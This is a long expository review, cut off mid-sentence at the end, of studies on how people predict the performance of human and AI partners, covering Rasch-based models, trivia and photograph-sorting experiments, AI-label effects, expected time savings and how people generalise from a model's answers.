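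The researchers extended the Rasch model to include both mechanisms and repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people. They concluded that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about their answers. *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an earlier version of the work, reports two experiments in which prior beliefs also mattered.

### Three levels of reasoning about a partner

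Moore and Healy's students made their predictions about someone they knew nothing about. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know what happens once a judge sees that person's scores, and they extended Jansen's approach from self-assessment to other-assessment. In their framework, a judge reasons at three levels:

- *Population.* The judge has beliefs about the group that she and the partner belong to. A chemistry teacher can predict how a new class will do on a test because she has taught similar classes. To compare herself with another chemistry teacher, she would think about chemistry teachers instead.
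- *Individuals.* She has beliefs about her own ability, the partner's ability and the difficulty of the task.
- *Signals.* She observes scores and has her own experience of doing the task. In earlier trivia experiments that the researchers simulate with their model, people expected others to do worse on questions that they themselves had taken longer to answer.

The equations for self-assessment start from a participant's real ability, a, and the real difficulty of a set of photographs, d, which the researchers estimate from actual scores. What she believes about each may differ from the truth:

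a_self = a + random error

d_self = γ × d + λ + random error

p_self = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_self − d_self)))

A positive λ means she thinks every set is harder than it is, so she expects too low a score. If γ is below 1, she underestimates how much the sets differ in difficulty. The last line is the Rasch formula with her beliefs in place of the real values.

To turn p_self into an estimated score, the model adds more random noise and divides the range from 0 to 1 into 13 equal intervals, one for each possible score from 0 to 12. A value of 0.60, for example, gives a score of 7 unless the noise moves it into another interval. Other-assessment uses the same procedure, with the ability and difficulty that the participant imagines for the partner:

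p_other = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_other − d_other)))

The equations leave open how a_other and d_other relate to the participant's beliefs about herself. Kumar and colleagues compare three possibilities.

| Structure | Partner's ability | Difficulty for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | Same as one's own | Same as for oneself |
| Differentiated by ability | One's own plus a learned difference, δ | Same as for oneself |
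| Fully differentiated | Unrelated to one's own | Unrelated to one's own experience |

An undifferentiated judge assumes the partner is just like her and never revises that assumption. A fully differentiated judge learns about the partner only from the partner's scores and ignores what she noticed while doing the task herself. A judge who differentiates by ability needs to learn only how much better or worse the partner is than she is, and she starts by assuming there is no difference.

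### One participant over three rounds

Suppose Nadia takes part in the experiment with a partner called Akira and differentiates by ability. For simplicity, suppose that δ can only be −1, 0 or 1, and that she initially gives these values probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Suppose also that scores are usually within about 3 points of what ability and difficulty imply. She finds the bird photographs moderately difficult, the dogs hard and the reptiles easy. The table uses Akira's scores from an example in the article (11, 7 and 8 out of 12), and the other numbers follow from these assumptions.

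| Set | Nadia's estimate for herself | Her prediction for Akira | Akira's score | Probability that Akira is more able than Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11 | 59% |
| Dogs | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7 | 76% |
| Reptiles | 8.8 | 10.1 | 8 | 69% |

In the first round, Nadia knows nothing about Akira and predicts the same score for both of them. The score of 11 makes it much more likely that Akira is more able than she is, so she predicts that Akira will score higher than she will on the dogs.

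Akira then scores only 7, but Nadia found the dogs hard, so her opinion of him rises again. In the third round he scores 8. Nadia found the reptiles easy and had expected about 10, so her opinion falls slightly.

An undifferentiated judge would have predicted 6.0, 3.2 and 8.8 for Akira whatever his scores were. A fully differentiated judge would have no reason to think that the dogs were harder for Akira than the birds, so she would treat the fall from 11 to 7 as evidence that he was less able than she had thought.

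### Learning about strong and weak partners

To test the three structures, Kumar and colleagues first recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 16 sets of 12 animal photographs and estimated their own score after every set. Each set had four labels, some of them hard to tell apart, such as Norwich, Norfolk, Irish and Scottish terriers.

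The researchers then paired each of 128 new participants with one of the 16 best or 16 worst performers. The new participants knew that their partner was a real person. They sorted the same photographs and estimated their own scores and their partner's. Half of them got both actual scores as feedback after every set, and the other half got neither.

Participants with feedback quickly learned whether their partner was strong or weak. Their first predictions were the same for both kinds of partner, but their average predictions for the two diverged within a few sets. On average, participants with feedback underestimated their partner's score by 0.08 points out of 12, while those without feedback underestimated it by 0.60.

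Errors in individual predictions partly cancelled out to produce the near-zero figure. Participants overestimated partners on sets where the partners did badly and underestimated them on sets where they did well. The difference between 0.08 and 0.60 could also be due to chance, since it is less than twice its standard error. Because feedback included the participant's own score, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeing the partner's score. The growing gap between predictions for strong and weak partners is better evidence of learning about the partner, because participants got the same kind of feedback whether their partner was strong or weak.

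Without feedback, participants underestimated their own scores by 1.54 points, much more than they underestimated their partners'. If imperfect information were the only cause, they should have made larger errors about their partners than about themselves, unless the partners were weaker than the participants judging them.

Across all participants and sets, predictions correlated with the partners' true scores at 0.40 with feedback and 0.27 without. But when the researchers calculated a correlation for each participant and averaged the results, the average was 0.28 with feedback and 0.41 without, so feedback appeared to make predictions worse. Predictions can raise the first correlation by reflecting how strong the partner is or how hard the set is. Each participant had only one partner, so the individual correlations reflect only whether participants predicted higher scores on the sets where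 their partner did better. Knowing that a partner is strong raises all of a participant's predictions and leaves that participant's correlation unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower figure to restricted range. Participants with feedback each followed either a strong or a weak performer, so the scores they had to tell apart varied less than those in the whole group. This explains why the separate correlations miss the main benefit of feedback, but not why they were lower with feedback than without it, since participants without feedback had the same 32 partners. Participants with feedback may have reacted too much to the partner's latest score, for example by predicting a low score on an easy set after seeing a low score on a hard one. The researchers did not test this.

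### Which structure fits best

For the 64 participants with feedback, the researchers compared the structures by using each one to predict a participant's next estimate of the partner from only the partner's scores up to that point.

| Structure | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points out of 12 | Average correlation per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | 10.60 | 3.3 | 0.28 |
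| Differentiated by ability | 8.92 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| Fully differentiated | 15.95 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The ability model performs best on every measure, but only slightly better than the undifferentiated model. The 95% confidence intervals for their squared errors overlap heavily (5.5 to 12.3 for the ability model and 7.3 to 13.9 for the undifferentiated model), though this does not rule out a reliable difference, because both models predict the same participants' answers. Even the best model is typically off by 3 points on a 12-point scale.

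The overall pattern of predictions supports the ability model more strongly, because only that model reproduces both of the following findings. Participants learned to predict higher scores for a strong partner than for a weak one, which an undifferentiated judge would never learn to do. Their predictions for the partner were also closely related to their estimates for themselves, whereas a fully differentiated judge's predictions would be unrelated to her estimates for herself.

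However, the design put the fully differentiated model at a disadvantage. No set appeared twice, so a judge who learned that Akira struggled with terriers never got to use that knowledge. In longer relationships, the same kinds of task recur, and people may well learn which ones a colleague is good or bad at. Participants also estimated their own score and their partner's after the same set, which may have encouraged them to base one estimate on the other. And because the partners came from the top and bottom of the first group, their abilities were unusually easy to tell apart.

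Kumar and colleagues suggest that people use a simple model because they have so little evidence. A judge can estimate a single difference in ability from one or two scores, but would need many more to learn which tasks a partner finds hard. They expect people to form more detailed pictures as they get to know someone. For example, a birdwatcher's friends may come to expect him to know a lot about birds without expecting him to know anything special about dogs or Renaissance painters.

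A good fit cannot show whether Nadia believes that Akira is one unit more able than she is or that every set is one unit easier for him, because (a_self + 1) − d_self equals a_self − (d_self − 1). But the two beliefs might lead her to act differently. If she thought the photographs were easier for Akira because he had seen them before, she would have no reason to expect him to do better than her on new ones.

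The researchers also did not preregister the study, so they could have chosen their measures and models after seeing the data. The ability model would be more convincing if it predicted the results of a new, preregistered experiment.

The framework partly reproduced older findings. In simulations of Moore and Healy's quizzes, it correctly predicted that people would overestimate their own scores on hard quizzes and rank themselves too low. But it predicted an overestimate of 4.33 points, compared with the observed 0.79. On easy quizzes, it predicted that people would rank themselves too high by only 0.06 points, compared with the observed 0.48. The simulations were run without access to the raw data and were meant only to reproduce the direction of the effects.

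### Extending the framework to AI partners

Everyone in these experiments was judging another human. To include AI systems, Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a level above the population. Humans and AI systems would then be two populations within a larger population of agents. Someone meeting a new AI system could start from their beliefs about AI systems in general or, if they had none, from their beliefs about agents of any kind.

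They also warn that people may be wrong to assume that the tasks they find difficult are also difficult for an AI system. Suppose a system scores 3 on the reptiles, where Nadia expects 8.8 for herself, and 9 on the dogs, where she expects 3.2. Because these differences cancel out, the best single value of δ would be about 0, and her predictions would be wrong by nearly 6 points on both sets. To predict the system's scores, she would have to learn which tasks are difficult for it as well as how able it is. *Human Mental Models of Self, Others, and AI Agents* (Kumar, 2024) extended the framework to several kinds of ability and applied it to people's judgements of AI partners.

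## How people judge an AI partner and a human partner of equal skill

To test whether people judge AI systems as they judge each other, researchers must keep a partner's results the same and change only whether participants believe the partner is a person or an AI. Kelly and colleagues did this in January 2023 with 203 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They followed the procedure of the animal-photograph experiment but used trivia questions. Half the participants judged another person with an invented name, such as Felix, and the other half judged an "AI system".

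Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice questions, four sets each on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. One question asked which Middle Eastern country has Damascus as its capital. After each set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's. Two-thirds of them then saw both actual scores, and the rest never saw any. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to $2 for estimating the partner's scores accurately, which gave them a reason to report what they expected.

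The human partners were the five best and five worst of 34 people who had taken the quiz in a pilot study. To find AI partners of equal skill, the researchers ran six language model set-ups, some based on GPT-3 and others on the smaller UnifiedQA. For each topic, they picked one set-up that scored about as well as the best people and one that scored about as well as the worst.

| Topic | Strong humans | Strong AI | Weak humans | Weak AI |
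|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of art | 75% | 77% | 30% | 29% |
| Video games | 74% | 73% | 51% | 52% |
| Cities | 71% | 71% | 34% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 90% | 60% | 63% |

Averaged over the four topics, strong partners of both kinds scored about 9.3 out of 12 and weak partners about 5.3.

No single AI system had these scores, because each AI partner combined answers from different set-ups. The same GPT-3 set-up supplied both the strong partner's answers on art and the weak partner's answers on mathematics. The researchers also matched the AI and human partners only on how many questions they got right, so the AI and the humans may have answered different questions correctly. Participants saw only the totals, so the experiment cannot show how they would react to an AI system that misses an easy question and answers a hard one.

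### Expectations before any results

On average, participants who saw no scores expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. The difference is statistically significant.

Whether 3.0 points was too much depends on the system. Someone who expected an AI partner to answer nearly every question correctly would have been wrong about these GPT-3 set-ups, but would probably be right about a leading system in 2026. The finding reflects what people expected from the words "AI system" in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release.

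When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to do badly on it too, but they expected the AI system to do about as well as usual. Kumar, who also worked on the trivia study, suggests in the 2024 dissertation that people may believe AI has "superpowers" beyond human capabilities.

The Rasch formula allows a simpler explanation. Suppose Nadia's ability is one unit above the difficulty of an easy set and one unit below that of a hard set, so she expects to score 8.8 on the first and 3.2 on the second. If she thinks Tom is half a unit more able than she is, she will predict 9.8 and 4.5 for him, a drop of more than 5 points. If she thinks the AI system is two units more able, she will predict 11.4 and 8.8, a drop of less than 3. Her predictions for the AI system vary less, even though she believes the hard set is as difficult for it as for her, because a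 very able partner does well on both sets and nobody can score more than 12. People who only think that AI is much better than they are would produce the pattern that Kelly and colleagues found.

### What feedback changed

Participants who saw the scores revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the strong AI partner about 0.6 points higher than the equally strong human partners, and the weak AI partner about 0.2 points higher than the weak human partners. Kelly and colleagues report no significance test for these gaps. Each of the four groups had about 34 people, so the smaller gap in particular could easily be due to chance.

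The remaining gap could come from participants' different priors about AI and human partners, so it does not show that they reasoned badly. If participants with feedback began with the same expectations as those without it, the gap started at about 2.2 points. For a Bayesian judge with bell-shaped beliefs, 15 sets of scores would reduce this gap to about 0.6 points if the prior counted for as much as six sets, and to 0.2 points if it counted for about one and a half. Neither weight would be unreasonable for a first impression.

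Participants' comparisons of themselves with weak partners are harder to explain. Participants scored about 3 points more than these partners on average and saw both scores after every set, but even at the end they predicted similar scores for themselves and the partner. They did this with both human and AI partners, so the label cannot be the cause.

### One ability or four

The models in the earlier experiments gave a partner a single ability, which cannot represent someone who is good at mathematics and hopeless at art. Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single ability with several. In the version that Kelly and colleagues used, the partner has one perceived ability for each topic, and each question draws on only one of them:

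p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_topic − d)))

For a question about Damascus, a_topic is how much the participant thinks the partner knows about cities. The model also estimates how the four perceived abilities correlate across participants. A high correlation between art and mathematics means that participants who thought their partner knew a lot about art usually thought the partner knew a lot about mathematics too.

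The researchers held back each participant's last four estimates of the partner and tested how well each version of the model predicted them. For AI partners, the version with one ability assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 16.2% to the score the participant chose, compared with 17.9% for the version with four abilities. For human partners, the figures were 16.4% and 17.6%. Guessing at random among the 13 possible scores would give 7.7%. The improvement is modest, but two other measures of fit also favoured four abilities. Participants evidently noticed that their partners, including the AI ones, were better at some topics than at others.

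They nevertheless expected an AI system that was stronger in one ability to be stronger in the others. Perceived abilities were much more strongly correlated for AI partners than for human ones, which Kelly and colleagues call a "general intelligence" bias. People can have this bias and still treat the four abilities as separate. Nadia, for example, may think an AI system is better at mathematics than at art and still lower her estimate of its mathematics after it scores badly on art.

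The correlations alone are weak evidence for this bias. They are calculated across participants, so they would also be high if AI enthusiasts rated the AI highly on everything and sceptics rated it low on everything. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because ten different people served as human partners, each with their own strengths, while everyone who judged a strong AI partner judged the same composite. That difference alone could make the ratings of human partners less uniform, though Kelly and colleagues report that the correlations between the partners' true abilities were similar for humans and AI.

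Better evidence comes from how estimates of the weak AI partner changed over time. This partner averaged about 7.5 out of 12 on mathematics and 6.3 on video games, but only 3.5 on art and 3.8 on cities. In the first round, participants' estimates for mathematics and video games were too low on average, yet after seeing the scores they lowered their estimates for all four topics. The poor results on art and cities apparently made them expect less of the partner on mathematics and video games too. By the fourth round, the estimates differed by topic, but much less than the actual scores did. Estimates of human partners differed more between topics from the start.

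A mistake of this kind could matter more in practice than the extra 0.6 points. If Nadia thinks this AI system is mediocre at everything, she will give it too many questions about art and too few about mathematics, even if her estimate of its overall score is exactly right. A partner assembled from several models cannot show whether real AI systems that are good at one subject tend to be good at others.

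### Do people judge AI by their own experience?

Kelly and colleagues then compared the three structures from the earlier research on human partners (no differentiation from oneself, differentiation by ability only, and full differentiation), now with four abilities instead of one. They fitted each structure to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the next round. The table gives the average log-likelihoods for participants who received feedback, where a number closer to zero is better, and adds the corresponding probabilities.

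| Structure | Judging humans | Judging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | −2.69 (6.8%) | −3.36 (3.5%) |
| Differentiated by ability | −2.00 (13.5%) | −2.18 (11.3%) |
| Fully differentiated | −2.13 (11.9%) | −2.13 (11.9%) |
| Random guess | −2.56 (7.7%) | −2.56 (7.7%) |

The undifferentiated structure predicted worse than guessing for both kinds of partner, so participants did not think their partners were just like them. For human partners, the ability difference predicted best, as it had with the animal photographs. For AI partners, full separation predicted best by a small margin, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge AI.

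Full separation's lead for AI partners is very small, 11.9% against 11.3%, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. Among participants without feedback, the order reversed by the same amount, with −1.72 for the ability difference and −1.77 for full separation. Two other measures of fit, which cover participants with and without feedback, favour full separation for AI by somewhat larger margins. The results suggest that people rely less on their own experience when they judge an AI system, but they do not show that people disregard that experience.

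The size of the perceived ability gap is clearer. When the researchers fitted the ability-difference structure to judgements of strong partners, they got these estimates of how far participants placed the partner above themselves:

| Topic | Strong humans | Strong AI | Extra for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of art | 0.83 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| Video games | 0.38 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Cities | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.93 |
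| Mathematics | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

For questions about cities, Kelly and colleagues translate the gaps into an advantage over the participant of 16 percentage points for a human partner and 27 for an AI partner. (The median ability and difficulty they report, 0.54 and −0.14, give about 15 and 25 points in the logistic formula. Their figures come out with a difficulty of 0.)

The AI label added a similar amount on every topic, between 0.80 and 0.94 units (last column), even though participants gave human partners much less credit for video games than for art and gave AI partners less credit for video games too. This even bonus looks more like a general belief that AI systems are competent than a set of specific ideas about what computers are good at, which might have added a lot for mathematics and little for art.

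### The same answers under two labels

The trivia experiment used one task and one pool of workers, and it compared different groups of people. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which each participant judged two partners. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The same formulas, based on a real person's results, generated both partners' choices and response times.

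After each choice, participants rated how confident the partner seemed, and at the end they rated how well each partner had done. They rated the robot's performance 0.70 standard deviations higher than the human's. The advantage remained (0.83 standard deviations) when the researchers called the robot a "computer algorithm" and removed its picture.

The fourth experiment is closest to the trivia study. People had decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Each of 59 new participants then saw 176 choices by one of these people. A random half of the choices were attributed to a computer algorithm and the rest to "another participant". Participants again rated the algorithm higher, by 0.63 standard deviations, although all the choices each of them saw came from the same person.

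But when 60 participants watched the partners identify the emotions on people's faces, they rated the two about equally. People therefore seem to have a rough idea of which kinds of task suit a machine, even if they distinguish little between art history and mathematics. All four trivia topics have clear right answers, so the 3-point expectation may not apply to work that depends on understanding people.

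Colombatto and Fleming also found that difficulty affected participants' judgements of a machine less than their judgements of a person. In the first experiment, each step towards an easier image raised the confidence participants attributed to a person by 0.78 points out of 100, and the confidence they attributed to the robot by 0.43. This resembles the weaker link between participants' own scores and their predictions for AI in the trivia study. A ceiling effect explains the result less well here than in the trivia study, because the average confidence attributed to the robot was 54, far from the top of the scale.

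The researchers traced the difference between the labels to beliefs about accuracy. In the last experiment, 57 participants first watched two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time. Participants still judged the one that had started better to be more confident (59 against 55) and more competent. The confidence ratings show that an earlier belief can affect how people see identical behaviour. The competence ratings are weaker evidence of this, because participants gave them at the end and may have correctly remembered that one algorithm made fewer mistakes in the first part.

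An AI label can raise expectations even when there is no AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a placebo experiment based on Fitts' law, which relates the time needed to reach a target to the target's size and distance. Participants expected to perform better with the supposed AI support than without it, and most reported noticing the support, but their ratings after the task were no higher than in the condition without the label.

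People also have expectations about a partner labeled human. Kelly and colleagues told participants that Felix was a real person who had previously taken part in the experiment, so someone much like themselves. Participants did not compare the AI system with an expert such as an art historian or a mathematician. By contrast, in research described in the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, participants strongly preferred human experts to AI for advice about health and, to a lesser extent, finance. They may not have thought the experts more skilled, since people may also care about who is accountable for a mistake. Still, the finding is a reason to read the 3.0 and 0.8 points as a comparison between AI and an ordinary stranger.

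### Human advice presented as AI advice

Kumar reports a further experiment on the effect of the label. Participants estimated how many objects a jar held from a picture of it. They then saw an adviser's estimate and the picture the adviser had seen, which could show the same jar from another angle. After that, they could revise their own estimate. All the advice came from people in an earlier experiment. Kumar told 200 participants this and told 75 others that the adviser was an AI.

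The weight of advice measures how far a participant moves towards the adviser's estimate:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 40, reads that the adviser estimates 60 and changes her answer to 50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.38 to 0.39 for advice labelled human and 0.46 to 0.49 for advice labelled AI, depending on the shape of the objects. Kumar takes this as a sign that people expected the AI to be better at the task, in line with the trivia results. This evidence is indirect because participants never estimated the adviser's accuracy. Kumar also gives no statistical test of the difference between the labels.

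The different viewing angles also tested whether participants considered what the adviser could see. Stacked disks are easy to count from the side, while upright cylinders are easier to count from above, and a separate group of participants recognised which views were better. Participants gave advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The evidence that they considered the AI's view was overwhelming for disks but weaker for cylinders and spheres. Assuming that participants considered both views, rather than only their own, made the data about 20 times as likely for cylinders and about 6 times as likely for spheres.

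Participants thus assumed that pictures they found hard to count from would also be hard for an AI system. Someone who fully distinguished AI abilities from human ones would not assume this. Unlike the trivia questions, the experiment gave participants an unusually visible reason to think about difficulty, and it gave them no feedback that could have corrected the assumption. Still, it suggests that people use their own sense of difficulty to judge AI when the source of the difficulty is obvious.

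### Expected time savings

What people expect of AI may have changed a good deal since Kelly and colleagues collected their data. Colombatto and Fleming published their experiments in April 2026 but preregistered them between December 2022 and September 2024. Two studies from May 2026 provide a newer comparison, though they are about time and effort instead of accuracy.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 600 Americans descriptions of short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medallists or summarising an article in one sentence. Participants predicted how long each task would take them alone and how long it would take with help from either an AI model or another participant. They expected AI to cut the average time from 97 seconds to 41, and another participant to cut it from 94 to 83. They also expected AI to reduce their mental effort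 much more than another participant would.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the companion study from *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. The 401 participants predicted that they would save 68.5 seconds with AI and 17.1 seconds with another participant. They expected AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks and a person to speed up only 5.

These predictions do not show that participants thought AI was more skilled. The researchers suspected that people already assume an AI system is competent, so they described the other participant as highly intelligent to make the two helpers comparable. If participants did see the two as equally competent, they expected AI to save more time for some other reason. They may have been thinking of how quickly a chatbot produces text, or of how long it takes to explain a task to a stranger. If they did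 not see the two as equally competent, the predictions mix beliefs about speed with beliefs about skill.

People expected AI to save them much more time than it did. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, separate groups did the same tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. AI users finished only 7.5 seconds sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks they took 10 seconds longer than people working alone. Participants accurately predicted how long they would take without AI, so the error was in their predictions about AI. AI users spent most of their time writing the prompt and reading the answer. In the companion study, participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic problem, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow.

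Neither study measured how much time a human helper saves, and people may overestimate that too. The studies can therefore show how much time people expect each kind of helper to save, but not whether they overestimate one more than the other. The tasks all took less than five minutes, and AI might well save as much time as people expect on longer ones.

Using AI did not make people's expectations more accurate either. Yu and colleagues had some of another 592 participants complete two tasks with the chatbot and others complete them alone. Afterwards, those who had used AI were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster without it, even though people who chose to use it on those tasks took about 7 seconds longer. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, participants saw their partner's result after every set, and a few sets of results brought the estimates for AI and human partners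 much closer together. Yu and colleagues hid the timer, so their participants had to judge speed by how fast the work felt.

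## How people predict an AI system's performance from a few answers

Participants in the trivia study saw only an AI partner's total scores, but chatbot users see individual answers and have to guess from a few of them what else the system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It describes how seeing a system's answer to one question changes what a person expects of its answer to another.

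### From one answer to a decision about use

Suppose Nadia is wondering whether an AI system could check a physics question for her. In this framework she goes through four steps:

1. She has a prior belief about the system's chance of getting the physics question right, say 70%.
2. She asks it something else, perhaps an algebra question, and sees it answer correctly.
3. She revises her belief about the physics question, say to 80%. If she thinks algebra has nothing to do with physics, she stays at 70%.
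4. She uses the system if her revised belief is above some threshold, which depends on how much a mistake would cost her.

The framework doesn't specify how she gets from 70% to 80%. She might apply Bayes' rule to a belief about general ability, as in the models of human partners, or she might use a cruder method. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure the change without assuming a theory of how people make it.

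The fourth step determines which questions the system gets. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a model that can answer everything another can, and more, never scores lower. But it can do worse when people choose the questions. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B is just as good at arithmetic and also masters multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics.

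Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind.

| Model | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 10 arithmetic, 10 single-variable, 10 multivariable | 20 | 10 | 67% |

B does worse on the researchers' measure, shown in the last column, but gives the user ten more right answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts c points, A scores 10 and B scores 20 − 10c. The user is better off with A only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is more likely for medical advice than for a quiz.

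Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for any two models related in this way, as long as the better one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. The proof uses a hypothetical user who gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real users might never behave like this, so the researchers needed data on how people generalise.

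### When people change their minds

Participants made 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, which covered school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. They estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. They earned $2.50 regardless of their accuracy.

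For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change it, and used those predictions to include more such pairs in the next round. After seven rounds, they had a model they could use in place of participants for pairs nobody had judged.

On 492 new pairs, this model reached an AUC of 0.81, which is the probability that it ranks a pair that changed people's minds above one that did not. Guessing would give 0.5. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People's generalisations therefore appear to depend predictably on the content of the questions. The model would probably do worse on ordinary pairs, because the researchers took the test pairs from the 1%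 with the highest predicted chance of changing beliefs and the 1% with the lowest.

The model predicts that a wrong answer about chemistry makes people revise their expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom does not change their expectations for arithmetic. It also predicts that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour affects what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a right answer hardly does. A judge who used the Rasch formula would show the same asymmetry, since almost any performer can answer an easy question.

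Overall, people were also more likely to revise their estimates after an error. Across 10,000 random pairs, the model's average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Someone who expects a system to be right 80% of the time learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people judge machines harshly. The figures also cover only the probability of a revision, not its size.

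### Do the expectations match what the models can do?

To answer this, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on 500 pairs of questions and compared the results with the beliefs a user would have formed. If b is the user's belief that the model will be right, each question earns

b, if the model is right

α × (1 − b), if the model is wrong

and the total, divided by the highest possible total, gives a score between 0 and 1. The number α is how much a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one gains. Using the model pays when b is above α / (1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% and α = 99 to a threshold of 99%.

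| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

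The numbers support this only weakly. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score depends almost entirely on how much the user doubted the model, on average, on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that the user gave it roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca's 0.392 means roughly 61%. A gap this small could easily be due to the choice of 500 pairs. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, so a cautious user might still come to less harm with GPT-4. The user is also simulated, with beliefs that come from the BERT model, and nobody in the study decided where to use an AI system.

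All eight models are also old by late-2026 standards. Current systems make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people have fewer chances to be wrongly confident in them, though people may also have come to expect more of them. Vafa and colleagues expected the generalisation function to change as people got to know the technology, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

Newer, related studies suggest that predicting a model's behaviour is still difficult. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that participants who saw only a chatbot's replies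 got worse at predicting its behaviour, although they were predicting its persona, not whether it would be right. Researchers may make the same mistakes as their participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model can define a concept such as metaphor, researchers can wrongly expect it to recognise examples too.

### Predicting people and predicting machines

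People might be as bad at predicting each other as they are at predicting AI systems. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale, with high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants knew that the answers came from either people or language models, but not which. This design kept the label the same for everyone and varied the answers, whereas Kelly and colleagues had varied the label and kept the partners' scores equal.

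Participants' confident predictions that an answer would be right or wrong were both correct more often when the answer came from a person than when it came from a language model. For language models, higher confidence did not clearly go with better results. Participants' opinions of AI cannot explain this difference, because they did not know when they were judging an AI. The rule they used suited the human answers better. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people, so it can't show how general the difference is.

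### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

One rule that would work for people and fail for machines is to assume that both find the same things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, which they revised in February 2025, call this human projection. They start from a judge who reasons about ability and difficulty much as in item response theory, and add an equation for the difficulty she perceives when judging an AI system:

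perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

If λ is 1, she relies entirely on what is hard for people. If it is 0, she knows what is hard for the system.

Their tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got a problem wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on those people found hard as on those they found easy. Someone who knew this would ignore human difficulty when predicting whether ChatGPT would solve a problem.

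In the first experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves before predicting and earned a little more money for accurate predictions. The figures for the easiest and hardest problems are approximate.

| Partner | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person, predicted | 85% | 30% | 64% |
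| ChatGPT, predicted | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT, actual | close to 82% | close to 82% | 82% |

Participants estimated ChatGPT's average performance almost exactly, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Next, participants saw whether the partner had solved one more problem, and they revised a prediction about a hard one. Their predictions rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux describes this as overreacting to successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones.

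The two reactions were not equally strong. From the published estimates, it is possible to work out how much difference it made whether the observed problem was one of the easy ones or one of the hard ones:

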